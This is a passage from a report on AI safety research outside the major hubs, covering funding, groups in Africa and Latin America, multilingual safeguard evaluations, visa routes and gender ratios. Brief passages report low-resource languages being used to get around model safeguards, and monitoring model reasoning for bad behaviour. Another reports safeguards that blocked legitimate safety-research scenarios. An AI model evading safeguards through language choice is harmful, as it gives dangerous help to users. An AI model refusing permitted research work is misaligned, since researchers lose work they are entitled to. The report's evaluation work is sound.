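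But a country's research topics can change over time, whatever their origin. J-AISI's roadmap now includes weapons and cyberattacks, which EA-linked researchers worried about long before Japanese ministers did. The change followed new models and national security concerns more than lobbying by the Tokyo groups. Funding limits how far such a change can go. 内閣府's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* lists ¥1.1 billion for governance and trust in Japan's regular AI budget of ¥502.7 billion for fiscal 2026, the same 0.2% share as in India's mission. J-AISI's supplementary funding raises the Japanese share to perhaps 1%.

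J-AISI plans to add about 30 people by March 2027. The independent groups want to hire about 35 researchers in 2027 but lack the money. So for now, a young Japanese researcher is more likely to find a job testing models or writing guidelines than one in alignment.

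## What AI safety research is done in Africa, Latin America and the rest of the Global South?

Most AI safety organisations in Africa and Latin America are less than five years old, depend on foreign grants and spend much of their effort training newcomers. McAleese's technical list includes no organisation with a clear main office in either region. The table covers the best-documented groups there and AI Safety Asia, and most of its figures come from the groups themselves. A dash means the date or sum is unknown.

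| Organisation | Base | Began | Size or reach | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | Nairobi | 2022 | Yearly seminar and fellowship | Donations for $12,000 stipends |
| AI Safety South Africa | Cape Town | – | Two courses with over 100 people each, ten fellows in 2026 | $251,000 in two grants, plus money for fellows |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | Cape Town | 2025 | University courses and workshops | British and Canadian governments |
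| Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub | Buenos Aires | 2024 | 250 members, 16 volunteers | $60,500 in four grants |
| AI Safety Asia | Manila | 2024 | 2,000 professionals in 16 countries | – |

### Africa

Cecil Abungu's ILINA Program looks for talented people across Africa who could work on risks from advanced AI. It started with a 12-week seminar for undergraduates and a fellowship, which now has governance and technical tracks. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, an online fundraising appeal, was still $79,950 short of its goal. It says alumni have joined leading governance organisations but gives no numbers. One ILINA scholar, Gathoni Ireri, has a psychology degree and studies how policy could reduce manipulation by AI. Ireri is also a research assistant at the University of Cape Town, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*.

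AI Safety South Africa received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy and $134,000 from the British AI Security Institute, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. In April 2026 it finished running a three-month fellowship on cooperative AI, which deals with how AI systems and people can work together without harmful conflict. Over 1,000 people applied for ten places. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists eight home countries, and only South Africa and Sudan are African, so at most four of the ten fellows came from the continent. The organisers also wanted to attract foreigners who have trouble getting visas elsewhere. One fellow, Omer Abead, designed a test of whether AI agents know when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents.

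Condor Camp, a programme founded by Brazilians, brought 24 people together in South Africa in November 2024. Eight of them later applied for entry-level places such as Anthropic's fellowship. All eight passed the first screening and two got further, according to Manifund. Six worked on building the field locally, which included starting the first AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, and two did evaluation work for the British institute. None of these was a permanent research job. Leo Hyams, who founded AI Safety South Africa, claims to have helped at least ten people move into the field, including a MATS fellow.

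The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched the African Hub in September 2025. The UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists plans for honours courses in AI safety, workshops on attacking models to find their weaknesses, and training for African policymakers. If the courses attract students, the Hub could let people in the region enter the field through an ordinary degree, which short fellowships cannot offer.

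### Latin America

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) is probably the largest AI safety community in Latin America, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey of the region by a Brazilian researcher. Its members have studied, among other things, whether a model's written reasoning can be monitored for signs of bad behaviour. Most of their research comes from hackathons and workshops. BAISH also runs courses and a research scholarship, which took six people in 2025 and will take 15 in its second round.

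According to Manifund's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, BAISH helped five members, including some of its own directors, get full-time jobs in the field and helped 20 get into outside fellowships and training programmes. The page lists 25 places on these programmes, so some people attended more than one, and eight of the places were at ML4Good, a short training camp. Five jobs is a reasonable result for a volunteer group whose courses have had about 80 participants, but the three employers named on the page (Equistamp, 80,000 Hours and Apart Research) are all foreign.

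Two of the better-known routes into the field in Latin America have closed: Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. A newer group, AI Safety Mexico, teaches courses and monitors the country's AI regulation. In Brazil, CEGIA brings safety into debates on governance, and a team linked to the Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, a set of hostile prompts in English and Portuguese about different minority groups. The team found that how readily a model refuses a harmful request can vary sharply with the group it targets. No Latin American university has a laboratory devoted to alignment.

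### Southeast Asia and the Middle East

AI Safety Asia (AISA) works mainly on policy. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy* describes a 12-week fellowship for junior researchers and government staff, starting with the Philippines and Indonesia. AISA says it has engaged more than 2,000 governance professionals since 2024, but "engaged" could mean anything from joining a fellowship to attending one event.

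The Middle East has no well-known independent AI safety organisation. The region's most visible AI safety work is at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, whose researchers have tested models' safeguards in Arabic.

### Do safeguards work in African languages?

Developers test their safeguards mostly in English. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examined how well these safeguards work in ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Wolof. Most of the team belong to Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages.

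The team first defined ten categories of harm, drawing on companies' usage policies and advice from two specialists in African AI governance. They then used Grok 3, xAI's model, to write about 500 scenarios for each language, set in a country where people speak it. Three people from that country judged whether each scenario was plausible and culturally authentic. For every scenario, Grok wrote two harmless and two harmful requests that differed only in intent, giving about 2,000 requests per language. Three paid native speakers labelled each request as safe or unsafe. The requests were translated by machine, and annotators checked the translations.

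The team then collected answers from ten models in both English and the African languages. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the answers from 0 to 100. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
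| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The best commercial model, OpenAI's Luna, was almost as safe in African languages as in English, while the safety score of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B fell by more than half. OpenAI also made the judge, which may have favoured Luna, but that would not explain Llama's drop. Small models matter because they are cheap to run, and so attractive where money and hardware are scarce.

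Weaker models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers were garbled or incomplete, which Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance". A test that checks only for dangerous help would score such an answer as safe, even though the model never detected the danger and might help once its grammar improves.

Safeguards are not always stronger in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that GPT models were often easiest to attack in Swahili or Javanese, as expected. But attacks on some other models succeeded 6 to 9 percentage points more often in English than in languages with little training text. Only 2.2% of answers showed that the model had not understood the request, so misunderstanding cannot explain the difference. The two studies used different models and prompts. A safeguard's strength in one language is evidently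 a poor predictor of its strength in another.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint test, led by Singapore's institute, that gave two open models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. It found a moderate gap, with safety in every language within roughly 10 to 15% of the English level. Nonsensical answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

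The team also used the AfriGuard data to train a filter that recognises harmful requests. The filter has 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and performed about as well as filters up to 30 times larger.

### Data workers and foreign models

Some safety work in rich countries has relied on low-paid workers in Africa. In 2023 Time magazine reported that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter for toxic text. Researchers who study such working conditions usually count as AI ethics researchers rather than AI safety researchers, even though the filter depended on this labour.

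Azime and colleagues faced the same problem on a smaller scale, since their annotators also had to read hate speech and sexual content. They paid annotators more than the average daily wage in each country, obtained signed consent, and offered breaks and support. They had a model write the prompts, partly to limit how much disturbing material people saw.

The project still depended heavily on foreign technology, and its two lead researchers work at Saarland University in Germany. The team used Google's software for translation and chose Grok 3 partly because other models' safeguards sometimes blocked scenarios on sensitive topics, which hindered research meant to improve those safeguards.

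Chile's national AI centre coordinates LatamGPT, an open model trained on text from the region in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. The project's main aims are sovereignty and representation, though owning a model also gives local researchers access to its inner workings. The Latin American survey found no systematic safety tests of LatamGPT.

### Join the existing agenda or redefine safety?

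Researchers in these regions disagree about whether to work on the catastrophic risks that concern their counterparts in Berkeley and London or to change what counts as AI safety.

ILINA is a clear example of a group joining existing work on catastrophic risk. Its suggested topics for 2025 fellows included how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risks, and what those governments could do to steer AI development. The best argument for this approach is that an engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable AI system would cross borders, and countries with weak health systems would cope worst. People in Nairobi therefore have at least as much reason to prevent such disasters as people in San Francisco. Another argument is that Latin American debate about AI already covers bias, jobs and surveillance, while hardly anyone there works on catastrophic risk, so one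 more researcher may add more there than on the other topics.

A commenter on the Latin American survey, who had analysed the options for early-career people in Chile, thought that most of the best opportunities were in the United States, China, Britain or the EU, and that there was rarely a strong case for preferring local work.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) argues for a wider definition of AI safety that covers ethical, economic and environmental harms, and includes protecting people and the environment, not only controlling advanced models. It cites AI-generated hate speech during the Tigray war in Ethiopia, the use of facial recognition by governments that tolerate little opposition, and AI-altered audio in Kenya's 2022 election. The evidence is uneven. For the Kenyan case, the paper cites a BBC article on false claims about academic qualifications,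 which is weak support for a claim about AI.

*Whose Safety?*, a paper whose first author is based in Belo Horizonte, makes the strongest case for redefining AI safety. It argues that whoever defines a catastrophe also decides whose suffering counts as one. Most AI companies' safety frameworks require action when a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or could escape control, but not when it discriminates on a large scale. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. These thresholds influence which tests people build and, through them, which research gets funded. A Brazilian or Kenyan group that joins the field as currently defined may therefore have to treat its own country's worst problems as outside its scope.

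Widening the definition of AI safety also has drawbacks. The African agenda runs from election interference to electronic waste, and a few dozen researchers cannot cover all of it well. Others call much of this work AI ethics, so a wider definition could bring more attention to existing work without producing new research. Neither camp can claim to speak for African governments. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examined 35 official statements and the strategies of twelve countries and the African Union, and found that governments put adopting AI ahead of governing it.

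In practice the camps overlap. Abungu, who leads ILINA, also co-wrote the African agenda, which borrows its three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report. Jonathan Shock, another co-author, directs the Cape Town university initiative that helped host the cooperative AI fellowship. Samuel Segun worked on AfriGuard. Safeguards that fail in Hausa matter to both camps, because they leave Hausa speakers less protected and give anyone who wants dangerous help a way around the English safeguards.

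The Latin American survey identifies another shared concern in "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could gradually lose influence over the economy and the state as AI makes them unnecessary, without any sudden takeover. Latin Americans have long worried about dependence on foreign powers for similar reasons. The dispute is therefore mostly about how to use very few people and very little money.

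### Compute, pay and funders

Compute accounted for 2% of the $20,500 budget for each Cape Town fellow, or about $410. Lambda, an American cloud company, also provided computing power. To save money, Azime and colleagues tested paid models with one version of their instructions instead of five, and checked refusals in only some of the models they studied. In March 2026 the University of Cape Town announced that it would lead Africa's first AI computing initiative for higher education.

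Pay is lower than in the hubs. BAISH wants to offer senior staff $36,000 a year, compared with at least £65,000 (about $87,000) at the British institute. BAISH cannot spend its existing grants on salaries, so its directors have paid for a part-time operations lead and community managers with their own donations. The region has few experienced people, and anyone who gains enough experience to supervise others can earn far more abroad or in an ordinary technology job.

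Foreign funders can also influence what people study. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded the Cape Town fellowship and oversaw its research, and fellows' topics had to fit the foundation's objectives. A donor who preferred another subject could pay for a fellow on a separate "wildcard" track. In Latin America, Coefficient Giving has been the main funder of safety training, with roughly $800,000 over several grants, by the Latin American survey's estimate. That is less than 1% of what the British institute receives in a year. Local institutions are wary of looking like an extension of an American movement's agenda. Relying on one funder is also risky. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a large donor to EA causes, led to the cancellation of outreach across the region's EA community.

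### Representation in international bodies

Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, and no Latin American government is a member or observer. Segun and colleagues reported in 2025 that no African country had a dedicated institute, and that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. At the Paris summit that year, Brazil announced an institute focused on environmental uses of AI. Two Brazilian think tanks have proposed a broader institute, but their proposal has no budget or legal mandate.

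Singapore has an AI safety institute, but that does not give its Southeast Asian neighbours a say in the field. Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) write in *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way* that voices from the region are often underrepresented in discussions of AI safety.

Membership gave Kenya a role in the joint language test. Four of the test's 46 named contributors appear to represent Kenya, the same number as Britain, and Kiswahili was one of the ten languages tested. The test covered neither Spanish nor Portuguese, probably because the organisers chose languages that the participating institutes could check themselves.

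## Can people outside the hubs move to them, or take part from home?

A researcher in Nairobi, Buenos Aires or Bengaluru who wants a supervisor or a paid job in AI safety usually has to look to the Bay Area or London. Moving there requires a visa, and getting an American work visa can mean entering a lottery and waiting more than a year. It is easier to start from home, because several programmes run online, but harder to turn that into a job.

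### Routes into the United States

| Route | Who can use it | Longest stay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-1 visa or visa waiver | Short-term visitors | Usually six months on a visa, 90 days on a waiver | No salary |
| F-1 with OPT | Graduates of American universities | One year, plus two in science and technology | The job must match the degree |
| J-1 | Exchange visitors with an approved sponsor | Six months for short-term scholars, five years for research scholars | Some must go home for two years afterwards |
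| H-1B | Graduates with a job offer | Six years | 85,000 new places a year, with exemptions |
| O-1A | People of "extraordinary ability" | Three years, renewable | Strong evidence of distinction |
| TN | Canadians and Mexicans in listed professions | Three years at a time, renewable | Only two nationalities |

Visitor status suits conferences and very short stays. The University of California, Santa Cruz advises its staff that B-1 visitors may do independent research or short training but may not draw a salary or do an internship. A fellowship that pays a stipend fits these rules poorly, but in earlier years MATS pointed foreign fellows to the B-1 or the visa waiver. A 12-week programme lasts 84 days, just within the waiver's 90-day limit. However, the waiver covers mostly European and rich Asian countries, and citizens of India, China, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa need a visa.

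Foreign students at American universities, who hold F-1 status, can work after graduating under Optional Practical Training (OPT). About 294,000 people used OPT in 2024–25, according to Higher Ed Dive's *DHS proposes $70K fee for initial OPT participation and $30K for extensions*. The application form costs about $500. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed fees of $70,000 for a first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later one (*Optional Practical Training Fees*, 2026). The university would have to pay before recommending a student, though it could pass the cost on to the student or an employer. DHS added that it might close the programme if it could not charge the fees. The present rules apply until DHS issues a final version, according to National Law Review's *DHS Proposes New OPT Fees* (2026).

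In November 2026, a judge blocked two other changes for foreign students. One would have admitted them for a fixed period of up to four years, shorter than most American doctorates. The other would have stopped them from taking internships unless their degree required one. Foreign doctoral students often rely on optional internships to spend a summer on a Berkeley fellowship. According to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026), the judge suspended the internship rule only while the case continues, and the government is likely to appeal the ruling on the four-year limit.

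The J-1 is the visa that best fits a fellowship. It has no annual limit and needs no petition to the immigration agency, but it requires a sponsor approved by the State Department. Berkeley Lab, a large government-funded laboratory, sponsors its own visiting scholars but cannot sponsor undergraduates, so it sometimes uses an outside vendor to bring them in. A small non-profit would normally have to use a vendor for all its fellows, usually under the J-1's intern or trainee categories.

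The H-1B is the ordinary work visa for graduates, and its rules favour research non-profits over companies. A company such as Anthropic or Goodfire has to compete for one of 85,000 places a year, of which 20,000 are for people with advanced American degrees. Universities and certain non-profit research organisations are exempt from the limit, according to *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026), a notice from the immigration agency USCIS. They can apply at any time of year. METR or Redwood Research would have a good case for exemption because research is a fundamental part of their work, while an organisation that mainly runs events or courses would have a poor one.

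Employers submitted 343,981 eligible registrations for H-1B visas for fiscal 2026, about four for every place, according to Legit.ng's *US fills all 85,000 slots allocated to 1 visa type for foreigners*. The places for fiscal 2027 are also filled. Under a newer rule, each candidate gets one to four entries in the lottery, depending on how their salary compares with others in the same occupation and area. That should help AI companies, which pay well.

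In September 2025 President Trump proclaimed that employers must pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the US. The rule applied to non-profits and universities as well as companies, and officials said exceptions would be "extraordinarily rare". According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a judge in Washington upheld the payment in December, but in June 2026 a judge in Boston struck it down as a tax that Congress had not authorised. Trump extended it for another year in September, and on 30 September a judge in California blocked the agencies from enforcing it until they had consulted the public.

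By October employers did not have to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). But USCIS intends to collect it if the courts allow, and appeals are pending in Boston and Washington. A non-profit with a budget of a few million dollars might reasonably decide not to risk having to pay.

DHS has separately proposed a permanent fee of $103,265, only for employers that compete for the 85,000 places. The law firm Greenberg Traurig estimates the usual government charges at about $3,380, so a start-up like Goodfire would pay more than 30 times as much as now. Exempt non-profits would pay nothing extra. The comment period closed on 24 September.

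The O-1A visa has no lottery. An employer or agent must show that the candidate meets at least three of eight criteria, such as important original contributions, published articles, judging other people's work and high pay. A researcher with several well-cited papers and some peer-review experience can often meet three, but a newcomer finishing a first fellowship usually can't.

A partner's right to work can also affect whether someone moves. Spouses of H-1B and O-1A holders usually cannot work in the United States, whereas partners of people on British work visas can.

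### Routes into Britain

British visa rules rely on salary and credentials instead of a lottery. The fees below were set in 2025, and the government raises them often.

The UK's Skilled Worker visa requires a job offer from an employer with a sponsor licence. The salary must normally be at least £41,700, or the going rate for the occupation if that is higher. The lowest salary in the AI Security Institute's advert, £65,000, is well above the general threshold. A charity pays £574 for a licence, and most decisions take less than eight weeks. These requirements are modest, but an organisation with three staff and no experience of hiring from abroad may still decide not to apply.

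The Global Talent visa is for leaders or potential leaders in research and technology. Applicants pay £766 and need an endorsement from a recognised body, such as the Royal Society or UK Research and Innovation, which can take up to eight weeks. They don't need an employer, so the visa is especially useful to someone who wants to split their time between a university and a non-profit, or to start an organisation.

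The UK's High Potential Individual visa is open to people who graduated in the past five years from a foreign university on the government's list. It costs £880, requires no job offer, and lasts two years, or three for people with a doctorate. The lists drew on world rankings and, until the government expanded them in late 2025, included no university in Africa, South Asia or Latin America, so a graduate of IIT Madras could not use the visa to look for work in London, as an equally good graduate of the University of Toronto could.

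Most people on these visas also pay a health surcharge of £1,035 for each year of their stay.

Someone coming to Britain for a 12-week fellowship can do research as a visitor but generally cannot accept a British stipend. The temporary Government Authorised Exchange visa is a better fit. It costs £319, and the host has to work through an approved exchange scheme, much as a Berkeley host needs a J-1 sponsor.

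### One researcher, two cities

Suppose a machine-learning engineer in Bengaluru has a master's degree from an Indian university. On 1 February 2027 she accepts a place on a 12-week fellowship in Berkeley that starts on 7 June.

The fellowship pays an approved J-1 sponsor to issue her papers. Berkeley Lab allows a month for this stage, so she has them in early March. She pays about $400 in government fees and books a visa interview, for which the wait ranges from a week to several months. Since September 2025 the State Department has told applicants to apply in the country where they live or hold citizenship, so she can't fly to a consulate with a shorter wait. According to Berkeley Lab, consulates can issue a J-1 visa no more than 120 days before the programme starts, which for her means 7 February at the earliest. She arrives on time if the wait is under three months, but misses the start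 if it is four.

She finishes the fellowship on 27 August 2027 with a job offer. If the offer is from an AI company that needs one of the 85,000 H-1B places, the next lottery is in March 2028 and the job can start on 1 October 2028, 13 months later. If she isn't selected, she waits another year, unless the company thinks she can qualify for an O-1A visa.

An exempt non-profit could apply straight away. For an extra fee of nearly $3,000, USCIS promises a response within 15 working days. She could begin that autumn if the non-profit applied before her J-1 status ran out and she stayed in the country. If she went home first, she would need another consular appointment, and the $100,000 payment would apply to her if the courts revived it.

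Some J-1 holders must also spend two years in their home country, or get a waiver, before they can hold an H-1B, according to Berkeley Lab's *Career Hires*. The rule applies to people with government funding and to people whose skills their home country has said it needs. India and China came off that skills list in December 2024, so the rule should no longer apply to a privately funded Indian fellow.

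In London, the exchange scheme sponsors her and she gets a decision about three weeks after applying. When she gets a job offer, an employer with a licence can sponsor her as a Skilled Worker, which takes about three more weeks once the paperwork is done. The table compares the two cities, excluding lawyers' fees and the sponsors' own charges.

| Stage | Berkeley | London |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for the fellowship visa | About $400 | £319 (about $430) |
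| Time to get it | One month, then a week to several months | A few weeks of paperwork, then about three weeks |
| Job at a large company | Starts October 2028 at the earliest, if she wins the lottery; about $3,380 | Starts within about two months; about £8,400 ($11,200) for three years |
| Job at a research non-profit | Starts within one to several months; lower fees than a company | Starts within about two months; about £5,800 ($7,800) for three years |

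London therefore costs more at present but is much more predictable. Most of the extra cost is the health surcharge of £3,105 over three years. The worker has to pay this up front unless the employer covers it. If DHS adopts its $103,265 fee, Berkeley will be far more expensive for companies but not for exempt non-profits.

The AI Security Institute's residence rule for security-cleared posts means our engineer would probably have to start at a company or a non-profit. Settling permanently is harder to plan in both countries. Indian citizens can wait decades for a green card because the United States limits how many it gives to people born in any one country. In 2025, British ministers announced plans to raise the usual wait for permanent residence from five years to ten.

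### Do visas decide who takes part?

Visa problems keep some researchers away from conferences. Canada refused visas to dozens of African researchers planning to attend NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018 and 2019. Partly for that reason, the organisers of ICLR, another large conference, chose Addis Ababa for 2020, but the pandemic forced it online. In 2025 NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City, partly because many people had trouble getting American visas. These cases concern machine learning as a whole, but safety researchers present at the same conferences.

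A US proclamation of December 2025 suspended visitor, student and exchange visas for some nationalities, including Nigerians. A Nigerian covered by it could not have joined a fellowship in Berkeley, even with an early offer.

Some employers cannot freely sponsor foreign workers. In January 2026 the governor of Texas told public universities and state agencies not to sponsor new H-1B workers without written permission from a state commission. These universities are exempt from the national limit on H-1B visas, but without that permission the exemption is of little use to a professor who wants to hire a safety researcher from abroad.

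Fellowships can work around visa problems, as the organisers of the cooperative AI programme in Cape Town hoped to do. MATS can place people in London if they can't enter the United States. But London also has mentors, so fellows may be there for reasons other than visas.

National figures are a poor guide to whether AI safety researchers can move to the hubs. New H-1B approvals for Indians fell by 28% to about 57,000, according to Mint's *Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle*. Mint appears to compare fiscal 2025 with fiscal 2024, so nearly all of the fall would have come before the $100,000 payment existed. Many of those visas also go to staff of Indian IT firms, who have little to do with AI research. In an autumn 2025 survey of 828 American colleges and universities, 92% of leaders said foreign students would probably choose other countries if OPT disappeared. Those leaders have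 an interest in keeping OPT, but they also know their applicants.

### Programmes people can join from home

| Programme | Format | Usual commitment |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Online courses with small discussion groups | A few hours a week for several weeks, or a short intensive course |
| Apart Research hackathons | Teams produce a small piece of research, online or at a local site | One weekend |
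| AI Safety Camp | Teams form around a leader's project | Part time for about three months |
| SPAR | A mentor supervises a research project | Part time for about three months |

BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit, teaches the basic arguments and methods, and its courses are often a newcomer's first organised contact with the field. Teams in Apart's hackathons submit a finished product, usually a short report that judges score, and the best can go on to a longer research programme. Members of local groups such as the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub can take part together and work to a shared deadline.

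AI Safety Camp began in 2018 with in-person camps and now runs online. Project leaders each propose a topic, then choose a team from the applicants. SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is closer to MATS because its mentors are often established researchers. But someone who spends ten hours a week on SPAR for three months works about 130 hours, compared with about 480 in a full-time 12-week fellowship.

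Some people move from these programmes into the hubs. A hand-compiled dataset of 647 fellowship alumni includes 13 links between SPAR and MATS and nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS. At least nine MATS staff mention BlueDot, AI Safety Camp or SPAR in their published biographies. Five were learners, and the other four taught, mentored, led research or managed projects. One of the learners, Skylar, was a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team for seven years and changed career in 2025 after taking part in BlueDot's courses and AI Safety Camp. Another, Rich, left a physics doctorate at Imperial College to become a software engineer. He took a BlueDot course in 2024 and a short training camp in 2025, then became a MATS fellow, and now works for MATS in London.

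These testimonies come from people for whom the programmes worked out. They don't show how many others took the same courses and found no job, or whether Skylar and Rich would have got in anyway. They are also better evidence about changing careers than about moving abroad. At least four of the five learners had already studied or worked in the United States or Britain, and a baseball analyst in Seattle who wants to move to Berkeley doesn't have to wait for a visa.

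The Buenos Aires group's record of jobs and fellowship places is better evidence of reach beyond the hubs, although it comes from a fundraising page. EquiStamp, one of the employers that hired from the group, has built tests and controlled environments for organisations such as Redwood Research. Contract work like this can let people work for a Berkeley organisation without moving there, because an American employer can pay a contractor abroad without sponsoring a visa.

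### What remote researchers miss

Some kinds of research lose little when done far from the hubs. Anyone with a modest budget can download an open model, study its internal workings, attack its safeguards or train it further. The AfriGuard team tested commercial models as paying customers, without needing to work inside the companies. Governance researchers mostly need documents and people willing to talk to them.

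Research on how companies train and protect their best models is harder to do remotely. Companies guard unreleased models and the numerical weights that define them, and are unlikely to let an outside collaborator on another continent handle either. Location can also limit ordinary use. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so a researcher in Beijing cannot officially run the same experiments on their models as a customer in Berkeley.

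Mentoring by video works when both people are awake at the same time. Buenos Aires is four or five hours ahead of Berkeley, so the two share three or four hours of an ordinary working day. Bengaluru is more than 12 hours ahead of Berkeley and shares none. Bengaluru shares two or three hours with London, and Cape Town shares at least six. By this measure, London suits remote researchers in Africa and India much better than Berkeley does, and Berkeley is better only for those in Latin America.

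Staying at home probably hurts people most in hiring, because employers rely heavily on references. A SPAR mentor can write one, but a mentor who has seen someone for an hour a week knows less than one who has shared an office with them for three months. Good public work can make up for only part of the difference.

Remote programmes therefore seem most useful at the two ends of a career. A beginner can learn the subject and find out whether they like it before giving up a job or paying for a visa. A senior researcher with a reputation can work with people anywhere and visit when necessary. The stage in between is difficult because people need months of close supervision and someone who will vouch for them. Local groups in Cape Town, Buenos Aires and Bengaluru could offer some of this without requiring people to get a visa, if the groups had enough experienced supervisors.

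## How large is the gender gap, and where does it arise?

Men outnumber women in AI safety research, but the size of the gap varies by group. Ratios measured since late 2023 range from 12 men per woman among the researchers who supervised MATS fellows to about two among recent applicants to MATS. None of these ratios covers the paid staff of safety teams at AI companies, non-profits or government institutes.

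### Ratios from 2023 to 2026

AE Studio's 2024 survey, which recruited alignment researchers through LessWrong, found about nine men to one woman. AE Studio later split the respondents by experience and saw no major differences, although the ratio seems to have been closer to five to one among those with less than six months in the field.

In response to the survey, MATS reported that in winter 2023–24 it had 4.6 male applicants for every female applicant, four male fellows for every female fellow and 12 male mentors for every female mentor. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) lists 63 fellows and 20 mentors, so about 13 fellows and one or two mentors were women. Twenty people cannot be split 12 to one, so MATS probably left out mentors whose gender it did not know. If it counted 12 men and one woman, a second woman would have halved the ratio.

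By summer 2024 the ratio of men to women among applicants had dropped to 2.6 to one, which MATS took as a sign of a large recent change in who was entering the field. The newest count outside MATS also shows a far higher share of women than the survey did. Seven of the 26 people who completed the May–June 2026 round of ARENA, a five-week technical course at the LISA office in London, were women, as were ten of the 29 in the round before, or 31% across the two rounds.

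### The MATS application records

The most detailed data on gender come from MATS's application records. In May 2026, while planning its autumn selection, MATS generated 31 short, publicly available analyses of earlier rounds. The overview (MATS, 2026) lists the findings MATS considers most robust, and none concerns gender.

These are working documents with visible mistakes. For example, MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that applicants are slowly becoming less formally credentialed, but in its table the share at doctoral level rises from 20% to 28% over four rounds. The share then drops to 8% in the fifth round, where the education levels add up to only 75%, which looks like a data error. The counts deserve more trust than the commentary, but MATS does not appear to have confirmed the gender counts in any formal report.

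The table below combines the counts in MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* with the number of completed applications. "Passed" means, roughly, that mentors judged an applicant good enough to take on. MATS recorded this directly in cohorts 9 and 10 and used a substitute measure in cohorts 7 and 8. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the range of underlying pass rates that fit the data reasonably well.

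| Cohort | Completed applications | Gave a gender | Women among them | Men's pass rate | Women's pass rate | Women among those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 878 | 517 | 126 (24%) | 8.2% (5.9–11.4) | 11.1% (6.7–17.8) | 14 of 47 (30%) |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 1,454 | 845 | 228 (27%) | 7.0% (5.2–9.4) | 5.3% (3.0–9.0) | 12 of 56 (21%) |
| 9 (winter 2025–26) | 1,296 | 700 | 205 (29%) | 9.3% (7.0–12.2) | 10.2% (6.8–15.2) | 21 of 68 (31%) |
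| 10 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 1,373 | 430 (31%) | 8.3% (6.7–10.2) | 7.0% (4.9–9.8) | 30 of 107 (28%) |

Women's share of applicants rose by seven percentage points over four cohorts, a rise that chance alone would not easily produce. The ratio of men to women fell from 3.0 to 2.1. Each cohort had between 11 and 25 non-binary applicants. Of the 70 in total, seven passed, too few to compare with the other groups.

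The main weakness of these figures is missing data. In every cohort, the gender table omits between 38% and 46% of people who completed an application. If only one in five of the 837 people missing from cohort 10 was a woman, women's share of all applicants was 27%, not 31%. The upward trend is more certain than the level. Even if every missing applicant had been a man, women's share would have risen from 14% in cohort 7 to 19% in cohort 10. That doesn't prove the trend is real, because a slightly larger proportion of applicants gave a gender in cohort 10.

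The rise was also less steady than the table suggests, since the ratio was 2.6 to one in summer 2024 and 3.0 the following winter. MATS left the summer 2024 cohort out of its analysis, saying it had collected no demographic data then, although it had published a ratio for that cohort. The data may have come from a separate form that only some applicants filled in, in which case differences in who answered may partly explain the fall from 4.6 to 2.6 within half a year.

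### What the pass rates can and cannot show

Women passed more often than men in cohorts 7 and 9 and less often in cohorts 8 and 10. MATS notes that the confidence intervals overlap in every cohort and calls the outcomes broadly comparable. But overlap is a weak test, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant, and heavy overlap may only mean that the groups are small.

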